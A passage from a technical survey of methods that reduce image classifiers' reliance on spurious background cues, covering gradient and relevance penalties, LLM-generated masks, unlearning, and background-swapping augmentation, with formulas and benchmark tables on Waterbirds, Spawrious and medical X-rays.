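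Such training helps a model recognise regions but offers little protection against a strong spurious correlation. Suppose that every butterfly in the training data sits on a flower and that no other animal does. The flower then satisfies ViLLA's loss as well as the butterfly does, because it appears in every image whose text contains "butterfly" and in none of the others. RaVL removes the flowers from the maximum and adds them to the denominator. The loss can then favour the butterfly even if no training image shows one without a flower, which reweighting whole images cannot achieve.

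That advantage is still theoretical. The COCO datasets had a strong correlation between cue and class, but Varma and colleagues did not report separate results for training data with no minority groups. Discovery would still need some butterflies without flowers in the validation set.

Later work on fine-grained training has moved towards more data and harder comparisons. *FG-CLIP* (2025) matches boxes to phrases from the caption and adds "hard negatives", descriptions of the same box with an attribute changed, such as "blue car" for a red car. RaVL's spurious regions play a similar role on the image side, as likely false matches that the model is trained to reject. *β-CLIP* (2025) reports results on a test that pairs each region with one correct description and ten false ones. On the hard version, plain CLIP scored 12.0%, barely above the 9.1% expected from guessing, and FG-CLIP with hard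 negatives scored 46.1%. The test measures how well a model distinguishes details, so a model with a high score may still rely on flowers to identify butterflies.

### Newer encoders

All the published results for RaVL's loss come from two CLIP models released in 2021, both with ResNet encoders. Later studies have focused more on discovering misleading regions than on the loss. Parent and colleagues included a CLIP transformer in their comparison, but they tested only adapted versions of RaVL's discovery stage. They use projection to edit the embeddings and correct the retrieval biases that their own method finds. In a search for "good" over a collection of faces with AIMV2, this edit brought the share of smiling faces in the top results back to about their share of the whole collection.

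*TRoVe* (2025) extends the search to models that interpret sequences of images, which may base a prediction on the background instead of on what has changed. In tests on 101 models with known biases, it found the misleading features 28.6% more accurately than the closest baseline. Knowing these features also helped to improve predictions at test time, whereas RaVL uses them in retraining. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) uses clusters of regions to benchmark how much 18 CLIP variants rely on spurious cues. Zaazou and Thomas do train newer encoders, including SigLIP 2, but RaVL is not among their baselines.

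The results may not hold for transformers. The loss treats a flower region's embedding as a description of the flower, but in a transformer that embedding may also contain information about the butterfly next to it. Pushing the embedding away from "butterfly" could then teach the encoder to suppress correct evidence, or to stop passing information about the butterfly to the surrounding patches. The second outcome might be desirable, but it could reduce accuracy in a model that classifies from a summary of all patches. A test on a current transformer would need to report both whole-image and region accuracy, because the two diverged in the ResNet models with moderately good discovery.

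## Losses that penalise evidence from outside the object

RaVL's contrastive loss moves region embeddings towards text embeddings, which an ordinary classifier does not have. But a training loss can measure how much the classifier's predictions depend on the pixels in each region. One family of methods does this and penalises reliance on pixels outside the object. These methods need masks for at least some training images, but the trained classifier needs no masks and runs at its usual speed.

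### Penalising input gradients

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured the dependence with input gradients, the derivatives of the model's output with respect to each pixel. A large gradient means that a small change to the pixel would change the prediction. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss is

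$$L = -\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the last keeps the parameters small. The middle term, known as the RRR penalty after the paper's title, shrinks the gradients on the marked pixels, which on Waterbirds would be the water and the forest. Ross and colleagues chose not to enlarge the gradients on the object because a confident prediction should often have small gradients everywhere, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

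The logarithm matters. Suppose there are two classes, and the network turns a score $z$ into a probability $p$ for "waterbird". Then

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_d} = p(1-p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the factor in front of the score's gradient is 0.0099 on the left and −0.98 on the right. A penalty on the probability itself would almost disappear once the network became confident, even if its confidence came entirely from the water.

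When the training set has no minority groups, a classifier that relies on the bird and one that relies on the background can both fit every training image. Unlike reweighting, a loss that penalises gradients outside the object can still favour the classifier that relies on the bird, because only the other has large gradients on the water in the background.

Validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing $\lambda_1$ when the validation images contain the same cue as the training images. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the classification term and the penalty are about equally large, which requires no group labels. In their tests, missing this balance by a factor of ten hardly affected accuracy, but a much larger penalty reduced the network to guessing.

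The main image test added a grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset. The shade of the square indicated the digit in training but was random in testing. A small network's accuracy fell from 96% on the ordinary digits to 55% with the squares added, and the penalty restored it to the original level. On a simpler artificial dataset, masks for 50 images, or 0.2% of the data, were enough to switch the network from one rule to another, as long as every training batch included some of those images.

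### Masks from text and from larger models

Drawing masks by hand is slow. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, took them from CLIP instead. Their method, GALS, gives CLIP the prompts "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird" and uses Grad-CAM, a method that computes heatmaps from a network's last convolutional layer, to find the parts of the picture that match. The average of the two heatmaps, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is a soft mask with the value $a_{id}$ at pixel $d$ of image $i$. A ResNet-50 then trains on $m$ images at a time. With $L_{\text{clf}}$ for the average classification loss and $s_i$ for the network's output, the full loss is

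$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{d}(1-a_{id})\left|\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_{id}}\right|$$

The penalty applies to the classifier's own input gradients, so the method doesn't use CLIP after training. The prompts can name a general category such as "bird", because the classifier learns the differences between classes such as gulls and sparrows.

Petryk and colleagues tested GALS on ordinary Waterbirds and on a version in which every training bird appears on its matching background. They also measured how often the highest point of an explanation map fell on the bird (the "pointing" score in the table), using a different map from the one in the loss. ABN is a network that learns which image regions to focus on without guidance from text.

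| Method | Worst group, 95% matching | Pointing, 95% | Worst group, 100% matching | Pointing, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.1% | 60.0% | 34.3% | 46.5% |
| Class weighting | 73.7% | 59.4% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| ABN | 65.0% | 51.7% | 41.6% | 26.0% |
| GALS | 76.5% | 69.4% | 56.7% | 59.3% |

GALS gained 3.5 points on ordinary Waterbirds, far less than group DRO or DFR. When the training data had no minority groups, it gained 22.4 points to reach 56.7%, while class weighting gained almost nothing. GALS is therefore most useful where image-level methods have no minority examples to reweight, although 56.7% is still poor for a two-class problem.

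A further experiment by Petryk and colleagues confirms that the mask can determine which rule the network learns. They kept the same fully matching training images but changed the prompts to phrases such as "a nature scene" and tested how well the network named the background. Worst-group accuracy was about 80%, compared with 72.9% under standard training.

The masks are coarse because CLIP's heatmap has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels of the image. When CLIP highlights the wrong region, GALS protects that region, and the classifier keeps using the background.

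Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, used a large vision-language model to judge the image features a classifier already relied on. Their method selects the training images on which the classifier is most confident, since shortcuts tend to be easy to learn. It then computes an explanation map for each image and groups the influential pixels into clusters. GPT-4o receives the image, the clusters and an expert's short description of the class, and writes an assessment of each cluster. A second prompt converts each assessment into a yes or no. The rejected clusters form the mask $A$ in the RRR loss, which is used to fine-tune the classifier.

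One test used knee X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared on 50% of the healthy knees but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points with GPT-4o and by 20 with GPT-5, with no loss of overall accuracy. Discarding images until the groups were equal raised worst-group accuracy further but substantially lowered overall accuracy. DFR didn't help.

The masks did not have to be very accurate. With the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, only 42% of the rejected clusters contained part of a tag, yet the worst group still gained 9 points. When Koebler and colleagues replaced their clusters with segments from SAM, a general segmentation model, the gain with GPT-4o fell from 16 to 11 points, because SAM often put the tag and the knee in one segment.

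The method is partly circular because its clusters come from the classifier's own explanation map. If the map fails to show a cue, the mask cannot cover it.

### Relevance in place of gradients

Ross and colleagues used networks with two small hidden layers. In deep networks with larger pictures, input gradients are noisy, so a penalty on them is harder to optimise. Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, replaced them with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the score of one class and passes it back through the network. At each layer, neuron $k$ divides its relevance $R_k$ among its inputs $a_j$ according to how much each contributed:

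$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k + \text{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}\,R_k, \qquad z_k = \sum_j w_{jk}a_j$$

Here $w_{jk}$ are the layer's weights, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ absorbs some of the relevance of weakly active neurons, which makes the map less noisy. At the input layer, each pixel has a positive or negative relevance for that class.

Their classifier, ISNet, minimises

$$L = (1-P)\,L_C + P\,(w_1L_1 + w_2L_2)$$

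where $L_C$ is the classification loss and $P$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights. To compute the background loss $L_1$, ISNet takes the absolute relevance of each pixel and divides it by the average over the object. It then pools the background values into one number $r$, using a rule between the average and the maximum so that a small but influential spot still counts. With the usual settings, $L_1$ is the average of $\log(1+r)$ over all maps. The division by the object's relevance is important, because otherwise the network could lower the loss by shrinking relevance everywhere. The term $L_2$ keeps the object's total relevance within a normal range.

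ISNet needs a map for every class, which lengthens training. If a triangle always appeared in the background of pug images and the loss covered only the map for "pug", the network could use the triangle as evidence against the other breeds, and "pug" would still score highest.

Bassi and colleagues added such shapes to photographs of three dog breeds and to chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, other pneumonia or neither. They tested each model on images with the same shapes as in training, with no shapes, and with shapes paired with the wrong class. Segmentation networks produced the masks. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the classes. GAIN penalises Grad-CAM maps, and "gradient × input" is ISNet with a simpler kind of map.

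| Method | Dogs: same | Dogs: none | Dogs: wrong | X-rays: same | X-rays: none | X-rays: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.434 | 0.195 |
| GAIN | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.306 | 0.219 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.464 | 0.458 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.544 | 0.417 |
| Background erased | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.518 | 0.618 | 0.619 | 0.618 |
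| ISNet | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

ISNet's scores barely changed when the shapes were removed or made misleading. RRR reduced the drop in scores on both datasets but did not eliminate it. The simpler map worked as well as LRP for the dogs, where the network had 19 layers, but not for the X-rays, where it had 121. This fits the explanation that noise in the maps grows with network depth.

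Bassi and colleagues also tested ISNet on naturally occurring cues. Medical datasets often take different classes from different hospitals, and *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) explains that each source's characteristics then become background cues for the class. In the tuberculosis data, every positive X-ray came from one collection and every healthy one from another, so there were no minority groups. On X-rays from the training sources, ISNet scored 0.974, slightly below standard training, which exceeded 0.985. On X-rays from other sources, ISNet scored 0.738 and standard training 0.566. For COVID-19, the scores on X-rays from other sources were 0.773 for ISNet and 0.546 for standard training.

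ISNet's advantage probably has more than one source, because ignoring the background cannot by itself explain it. A comparison model that erased everything outside the lungs before classifying scored only 0.645 on the external COVID-19 images, much lower than ISNet. Bassi and colleagues suggest that this model may have learned from the outline of the erased area.

### Clean maps and hidden cues

All these losses act on a map of what the model uses, and critics object that a model can produce a cleaner map and still use the cue. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this objection in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospitals, with 90% of the patients with the condition coming from one hospital in training and from the other in testing. A second dataset tied pneumonia in the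 same way to the direction from which the X-ray was taken. The masks were a circle excluding the edges of the image for the heart task and boxes around the affected areas for pneumonia.

Besides RRR, they tested GradMask, which penalises gradients of the difference between the two class scores, and a method of their own called ActDiff. ActDiff makes a copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ of each picture with the background pixels shuffled and penalises the distance between the network's internal representations $o$ of the two versions:

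$$L = L_{\text{clf}} + \lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

In the table, "overlap" is the intersection of the mask and the most influential pixels, divided by their union. Input gradients determine which pixels are most influential. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Hospital cue: AUC | Hospital cue: overlap | Direction cue: AUC | Direction cue: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
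| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Training on masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

With the direction cue, GradMask had the cleanest saliency maps, but its AUC was no better than chance (0.5). ActDiff had the highest AUC, although its maps were no cleaner than those from standard training. With the hospital cue, training on masked images gave the best AUC but did not change the maps. Viviano and colleagues found a strong link between overlap and AUC only on artificial images, where the cue was a small box in a corner. They concluded that maps are unreliable for diagnosing poor generalisation.

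GALS's results show a similar mismatch on the fully matching version of Waterbirds. ABN had the lowest pointing score, pointing at the bird in 26.0% of images compared with 46.5% for standard training, but its worst-group accuracy was better than that of standard training.

These results have several possible causes, not all of which imply that the maps are wrong. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the lungs as well as the shoulders, so GradMask may have moved the network's attention to the lungs, where it could still find the cue. In that case the map was accurate, but the mask was not enough to exclude the cue. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods cannot remove cues inside the mask, and that a filter learned inside the mask may respond to similar patterns outside it, which would make a robust model's map highlight areas outside the mask.

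RRR is weak evidence either way, because it had little effect on the maps or the accuracy for the direction cue. Viviano and colleagues tried penalty weights only up to 10, whereas Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 and Petryk and colleagues used 10,000. But the scales are not directly comparable, and a weight of 1 was enough for Koebler and colleagues on knee X-rays.

But a map can also be clean while the model uses a cue that the mask covers, because an input gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. Suppose the score depends on the brightness $s$ of a corner square through $1/(1+e^{-20(s-0.5)})$. At $s = 0$ and at $s = 1$, the gradient is about 0.0009, so the penalty is negligible. Yet changing the square from black to white moves the score from almost 0 to almost 1.

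Grad-CAM has a different weakness. Bassi and colleagues argue that a network can learn to produce clean Grad-CAM maps while the background still drives its output, and GAIN's drop from 0.935 to 0.100 on the dogs shows that penalising such maps can give little protection. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where cells over the dog may already contain information about the background.

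They defend LRP by arguing that a background cue can reach the output only by influencing neurons in every layer on the way. LRP traces these contributions back layer by layer, so removing the background's relevance should also remove the cue's influence. This is a reason to expect LRP to work better than Grad-CAM, but it is not a guarantee, because LRP approximates each neuron's behaviour near the current input. The stronger evidence is that ISNet's scores stayed the same when the shapes changed, because that test does not depend on any map.

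### Predictions built from segments

A map can't disagree with the model if the prediction is simply the sum of the map's parts. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, built a classifier of this kind, called SEG-MIL-CBM. CLIP selects concepts that fit the picture, a detector finds them, and SAM cuts out the corresponding segments. The classifier encodes each segment as a separate masked image, which prevents the mixing of object and background that affects region embeddings. It then scores the segment's concepts and adds up the results:

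$$\ell_y = \sum_i \alpha_{i,y}\,g_{i,y}, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{i,y} = 1$$

Here $\ell_y$ is the score of class $y$, $g_{i,y}$ is the evidence for that class in segment $i$, and $\alpha_{i,y}$ is a learned weight. Training uses no group labels and combines the classification loss with a term that keeps the concept scores close to CLIP's.

The model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier concept-based model in the comparison and 92.9% for DFR. On generated pictures of dogs in snow or jungle, its worst-group accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 75.6% for standard training and 86.7% for group DRO. The segments contributed only part of the improvement. Using a transformer encoder, the model reached 71.3% on Waterbirds with segments and 68.7% when it treated the whole picture as one segment.

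The exact sum shows when a model relies on the background but does not prevent it, because the loss does not penalise background segments. When Eisenberg and colleagues kept only the foreground segments of 1,000 test images, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1%. The full model was therefore still using the background, and this lowered its worst-group accuracy.

### Unlearning the background

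Another answer to the objection is to leave out the map and penalise the model's answer to a picture that contains only the background. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that answer questions such as "Is there a bird in the image?". Its method, PURGE, builds a retain set $D_r$ of answers that the model should keep and a forget set $D_f$ of answers that it should give up. There are three versions:

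- PURGE-D uses masks to keep the object alone in one set and the background alone in the other.
- PURGE-H retains questions that the model answers correctly and forgets its mistakes, including those on pictures from which the object has gone.
- PURGE-M retains pictures of the object without its usual surroundings and forgets pictures of the surroundings without the object.

The most successful of its three training objectives was usually negative preference optimisation (NPO). Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training gives to an unwanted answer, $p_0$ the probability that the original model gave to it, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ the usual loss on the retain set. NPO minimises

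$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \frac{2\lambda}{\beta}\,\underset{D_f}{\text{mean}}\,\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{p}{p_0}$$

The forget term pushes down the log probability of the unwanted answer with a strength of $2\lambda\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. This equals $\lambda$ at the start, when $\rho = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to $0.18\lambda$ once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start. Minimising the log probability directly would keep pushing at full strength, which can damage the rest of the model.

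On Waterbirds with a CLIP ResNet-50, PURGE-M reached a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, about two points above the method of Yang and colleagues. Its average accuracy was 90.9%, compared with their 84.7%. PURGE-M also improved models that generate text. On a test set built in the same way as the training partitions, it raised worst-group accuracy from 32.0% to 60.1% for LLaVA-1.6-7B, from 46.3% to 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 47.5% to 59.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. The paper compares these figures with 40.8% for RaVL, but that number matches RaVL's published average for CLIP models on other data, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

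The most direct test used pictures that contained the usual surroundings but not the object. The original model wrongly reported the object in 56% to 65% of them, and the PURGE versions in 12% to 23%. On a separate benchmark, POPE, PURGE-M raised the share of present objects that LLaVA recognised from 54.5% to 96.2%, so the lower error rate is unlikely to come from answering "no" to everything. On three benchmarks, fewer than 1% of all answers changed from right to wrong.

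In these larger models, PURGE freezes the vision encoder and trains small additions to the language model. In two of the three models, it also trains the layer that connects the language model to the encoder. The encoder's output therefore still contains the same information about the background, and training changes only how the rest of the model uses that output.

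## Training on recombined objects and backgrounds

The losses in the previous section discourage a model from using the background, but most of them leave the correlation in the training images. Another approach removes it by cutting out objects and pasting them onto other backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues used the same operation to create the correlation in Waterbirds.

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds can create images for a group that has none, which reweighting cannot do. Suppose the training set contains only the 3,498 landbirds on land and the 1,057 waterbirds on water. Separating each bird from its background and recombining them can produce 3,498 × 1,057, or about 3.7 million, images of landbirds on water, and as many of waterbirds on land.

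If the choice of background $b$ ignores the class $y$ of the bird, then

$$P(y \mid b) = P(y)$$

and the background no longer helps to predict the class. A classifier that uses only the background is right on every original picture. If each bird appears equally often in the recombined pictures, the same classifier can reach at most 77%, the share of landbirds, while a classifier that recognises birds can still reach 100%. The training loss now favours the second classifier.

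### Factual and counterfactual images

Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, make two new images from each training image. The factual image keeps the object and replaces the background. The counterfactual image keeps the background and replaces the object. With $m$ for the object mask and $\hat x$ for the replacement pixels, they are

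$$x_{\text{f}} = m \odot x + (1-m)\odot \hat x, \qquad x_{\text{cf}} = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \hat x$$

If $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the network gives to the original class $y$, the loss for one training image is

$$L = -\log p_y(x) - \log p_y(x_{\text{f}}) - \log\big(1 - p_y(x_{\text{cf}})\big)$$

The first two terms reward the network for correctly classifying the bird on its original background and on a new one. The third penalises it for predicting "waterbird" when the image shows only the lake.

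With two classes, any probability not given to "waterbird" goes to "landbird", so the third term trains the network to classify an empty lake as a landbird. The loss is still 0.69 when the network is undecided and gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 when that probability is 0.1. Chang and colleagues found that training the network to give all classes equal probability on these images worked poorly, although it seems more natural.

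They tested several ways of filling the replaced area on Waterbirds, including random noise, shuffled pixels, a repeated piece of the background, and a generative network that produces a plausible background. The table gives accuracy on test birds shown on their usual background and on the opposite one.

| Addition to standard training | Usual background | Opposite background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% |
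| Penalty on input gradients | 98.4% | 77.6% |
| Counterfactual, shuffled pixels | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Counterfactual, repeated background | 96.1% | 81.6% |
| Counterfactual, generated background | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Factual, random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Factual (noise) and counterfactual (generated) | 94.8% | 89.6% |
| The same two with the gradient penalty | 94.8% | 90.6% |

The last column combines both minority groups, and 78% of its images are landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy could therefore be lower than these figures.

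Adding counterfactual images with shuffled pixels gave worse results than adding none. One likely reason is that a patch of noise marks the picture as counterfactual, so the network can lower the third term by responding to the noise while still using the water in ordinary pictures. A realistic filling doesn't mark the picture this way, which fits Chang and colleagues' observation that counterfactual images work best when the filling looks natural.

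The outline of the removed object can cause a similar problem. Chang and colleagues removed rectangular boxes around objects in their tests on ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, because the exact outline would still reveal the object. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of models that identify individual jaguars by their coats. A jaguar-shaped hole still reveals the animal's pose and the camera's framing, so the study fills the hole with generated background before measuring how much a model relies on the surroundings.

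The ImageNet-9 results also suggest that factual images improve accuracy more, while counterfactual images do more to reduce reliance on the background. On test pictures with backgrounds from another class, accuracy was 47.5% with standard training, 53.3% with factual images and 50.0% with counterfactual images. Swapping the background raised the probability of the new background's class by 10.1 percentage points with standard training, 9.2 with factual images and 7.4 with counterfactual images. Factual images also improved accuracy on unchanged pictures, from 82.0% to 83.5%, so part of their benefit probably comes from having more training data.

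### The AutoBackSwap algorithm

Chang and colleagues needed a mask or box for every image they altered, and their loss has three parts to balance. Roder and Schweighofer propose a simpler procedure, AutoBackSwap, which learns to find the objects from a few hundred labelled images and trains with the ordinary classification loss. It has three steps:

1. **Detect.** A small network divides each training image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches and estimates the probability that each patch belongs to the object.
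2. **Fill in.** A generative network called AOT-GAN fills the gap that the object leaves, which gives a complete background.
3. **Recombine.** For each training example, the algorithm draws an object and, independently, a background. It rotates, resizes and shifts the object, pastes it onto the background and gives the result the object's class.

The detection step uses two thresholds on the patch probabilities $p$:

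$$x_{\text{fg}} = x \odot \mathbf{1}[p > t_{\text{high}}], \qquad x_{\text{bg}} = g\big(x \odot \mathbf{1}[p < t_{\text{low}}]\big)$$

where $g$ is the generative network. Doubtful patches at the edge of a bird go into neither part. A strict threshold for the object keeps the old background out of the cut-out, since a rim of water around every waterbird would preserve the correlation. A generous threshold for removal matters because the generative network may complete a leftover wing into a new bird.

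Ideally, the algorithm would choose water or land with equal probability and then draw a background of that kind, but this requires background labels. Roder and Schweighofer instead choose a class at random and draw a background from that class's pictures. When the training set has no minority groups, the two rules are identical, because each class has only one kind of background. Drawing from all backgrounds together, most of which show land, lowered worst-group accuracy only from 92.2% to 91.7%. Any rule that ignores the class of the pasted object removes the correlation, so an even mix of backgrounds is not essential.

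The choice of filling matters less here than it did for Chang and colleagues. Filling with AOT-GAN gave a worst-group accuracy only about two points higher than simple fillings did, such as the average colour of the background. This makes sense because any flaw in a recombined background comes from a different picture, whose object has nothing to do with the new label, so the flaw doesn't help the network predict that label.

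### Waterbirds with and without minority groups

Roder and Schweighofer trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without minority groups. They compared AutoBackSwap with Chang and colleagues' approach and with several image-level methods, including DFR and group DRO. DFR refits the last layer on balanced groups, while group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

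| Method | ResNet-50, with minority groups | ResNet-50, without | ViT, with minority groups | ViT, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 22.2% | 59.9% | 19.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

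When the training data includes minority groups, AutoBackSwap's advantage is modest. DFR usually reaches 92% to 93% in other papers, about the same as AutoBackSwap does here. Group DRO's 82.2% is also well below its usual result, possibly because Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training.

As expected from the argument about empty groups, all the image-level methods in the table did worse than standard training when there were no minority groups, while AutoBackSwap lost less than a point with the ResNet. General-purpose augmentation did not work as a replacement for swapping backgrounds. When Roder and Schweighofer blended images, pasted rectangular pieces of one into another and changed their colours, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%.

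AutoBackSwap also beat the approach of Chang and colleagues, even though theirs used exact masks for the whole training set. Roder and Schweighofer gave both methods the same generative network, so the quality of the filling probably doesn't explain the gap. A more plausible explanation is that Chang and colleagues include the original images in their loss, and in those images the background still predicts the class, whereas AutoBackSwap trains only on recombined images. No experiment has tested the effect of this difference alone.

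The large drop with the transformer, from 79.1% to 45.5%, is harder to interpret because Roder and Schweighofer adapted the optimiser settings by a general rule without retuning each method. This may hurt a method with three loss terms more than one with a single term.

### Generated dogs and vehicles

Waterbirds is an easy case for methods that paste objects onto new backgrounds, because its test images were also made by pasting. They have the same kind of edges and lighting as the cut-out birds a network trains on. Datasets of generated images avoid this overlap because an image model produces the object and its background together.

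For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six kinds of background. They captioned each picture with another model and discarded those whose captions lacked important words such as "dog". Every breed already has the same number of images, so balancing the classes cannot help.

In the one-to-one design, one of the dataset's two designs, each breed has its own usual background, and a small share of each breed's images has a background common to all breeds. In the hard version, for example, the training images mostly show bulldogs in the jungle, dachshunds on mountains, labradors in snow and corgis in the desert, with the rest on a beach. In the test images, bulldogs appear on mountains and dachshunds in snow. Lynch and colleagues found that, after standard training, the most common error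 was to classify a dachshund as a labrador, the breed that training had associated with snow.

In the many-to-many design, two breeds share two backgrounds, and the other two breeds share two different backgrounds. No training image shows a breed on the other pair's backgrounds, so a classifier can be right on every training image by using the background to choose the pair and the dog to choose within the pair. The test images swap the backgrounds between the pairs, so this classifier always chooses the wrong pair.

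In tests with a ResNet-50, Roder and Schweighofer found the following worst-group accuracies. The difficulty labels of the many-to-many versions differ between the *Spawrious* paper and its code, and the table uses the labels from the code.

| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, medium | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
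| Standard training | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 45.2% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 49.8% | 39.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.9% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| Factual and counterfactual images | 93.3% | 70.4% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 64.3% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 79.6% | 90.3% | 79.6% | 92.4% | 87.2% | 79.9% |

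In the one-to-one design, group DRO can use the common background, and it improved on standard training at all three levels. In the many-to-many design, group DRO did slightly worse than standard training, while the two methods that alter backgrounds gained between 8 and 27 points. AutoBackSwap and the approach of Chang and colleagues performed similarly in this design, so AutoBackSwap's large lead on Waterbirds did not carry over.

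Zero-shot CLIP beat every trained method in three of the six tests, by 9 to 18 points. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that dogs are common in CLIP's training data and that these breeds are not strongly correlated with these backgrounds there. The same CLIP model did poorly on Waterbirds, so its robustness depends on the task. It is also far larger than a ResNet-50. Both CLIP and Stable Diffusion trained on images from LAION, so pictures generated by Stable Diffusion may be unusually easy for CLIP.

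As with Waterbirds, baselines vary between papers. On the hard one-to-one version, a ResNet-50 with standard training averaged 71.3% in Lynch and colleagues' original tests and 87.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's. This difference is larger than the gain from most methods.

Roder and Schweighofer also generated Spurious Vehicles, a dataset with the many-to-many design. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, with 256 pictures for each of the 16 combinations. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 9.5%, DFR 9.2% and group DRO 4.8%. Chang and colleagues' method reached 87.5% and AutoBackSwap 87.2%, or 90.1% with full segmentation masks in place of its own detector. The gap between these two methods and the image-level ones is even wider than on *Spawrious*, but the dataset has only 4,096 pictures and its design suits methods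 that separate an object from its surroundings.

### Averaging an object over many backgrounds

AutoBackSwap trains a classifier for one task, so a new task requires new training. Zaazou and Thomas's Background-invariant Anchor Pre-training (BAP) instead uses pasted images to change the encoder of a vision-language model, so that one encoder can serve several tasks about the same kind of object.

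It starts from the idea that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for the background. To test this, Zaazou and Thomas encoded 300,000 pasted scenes, along with the object and the background of each one separately. With $v_a$, $v_b$ and $v_{a,b}$ for the embeddings of the object, the background and the scene, all scaled to length 1, their additivity score is

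$$S = \frac{\langle v_{a,b},\, v_a + v_b\rangle}{\lVert v_a + v_b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the scene embedding points in the same direction as the sum. Among transformers of similar size, SigLIP 2 scored 0.91, CLIP 0.82, a network trained on ImageNet labels 0.72, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, 0.66.

These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Suppose an encoder ignored the background entirely, so that $v_{a,b} = v_a$. If the object and background embeddings have a cosine similarity of $c$, the score would be

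$$S = \frac{1 + c}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

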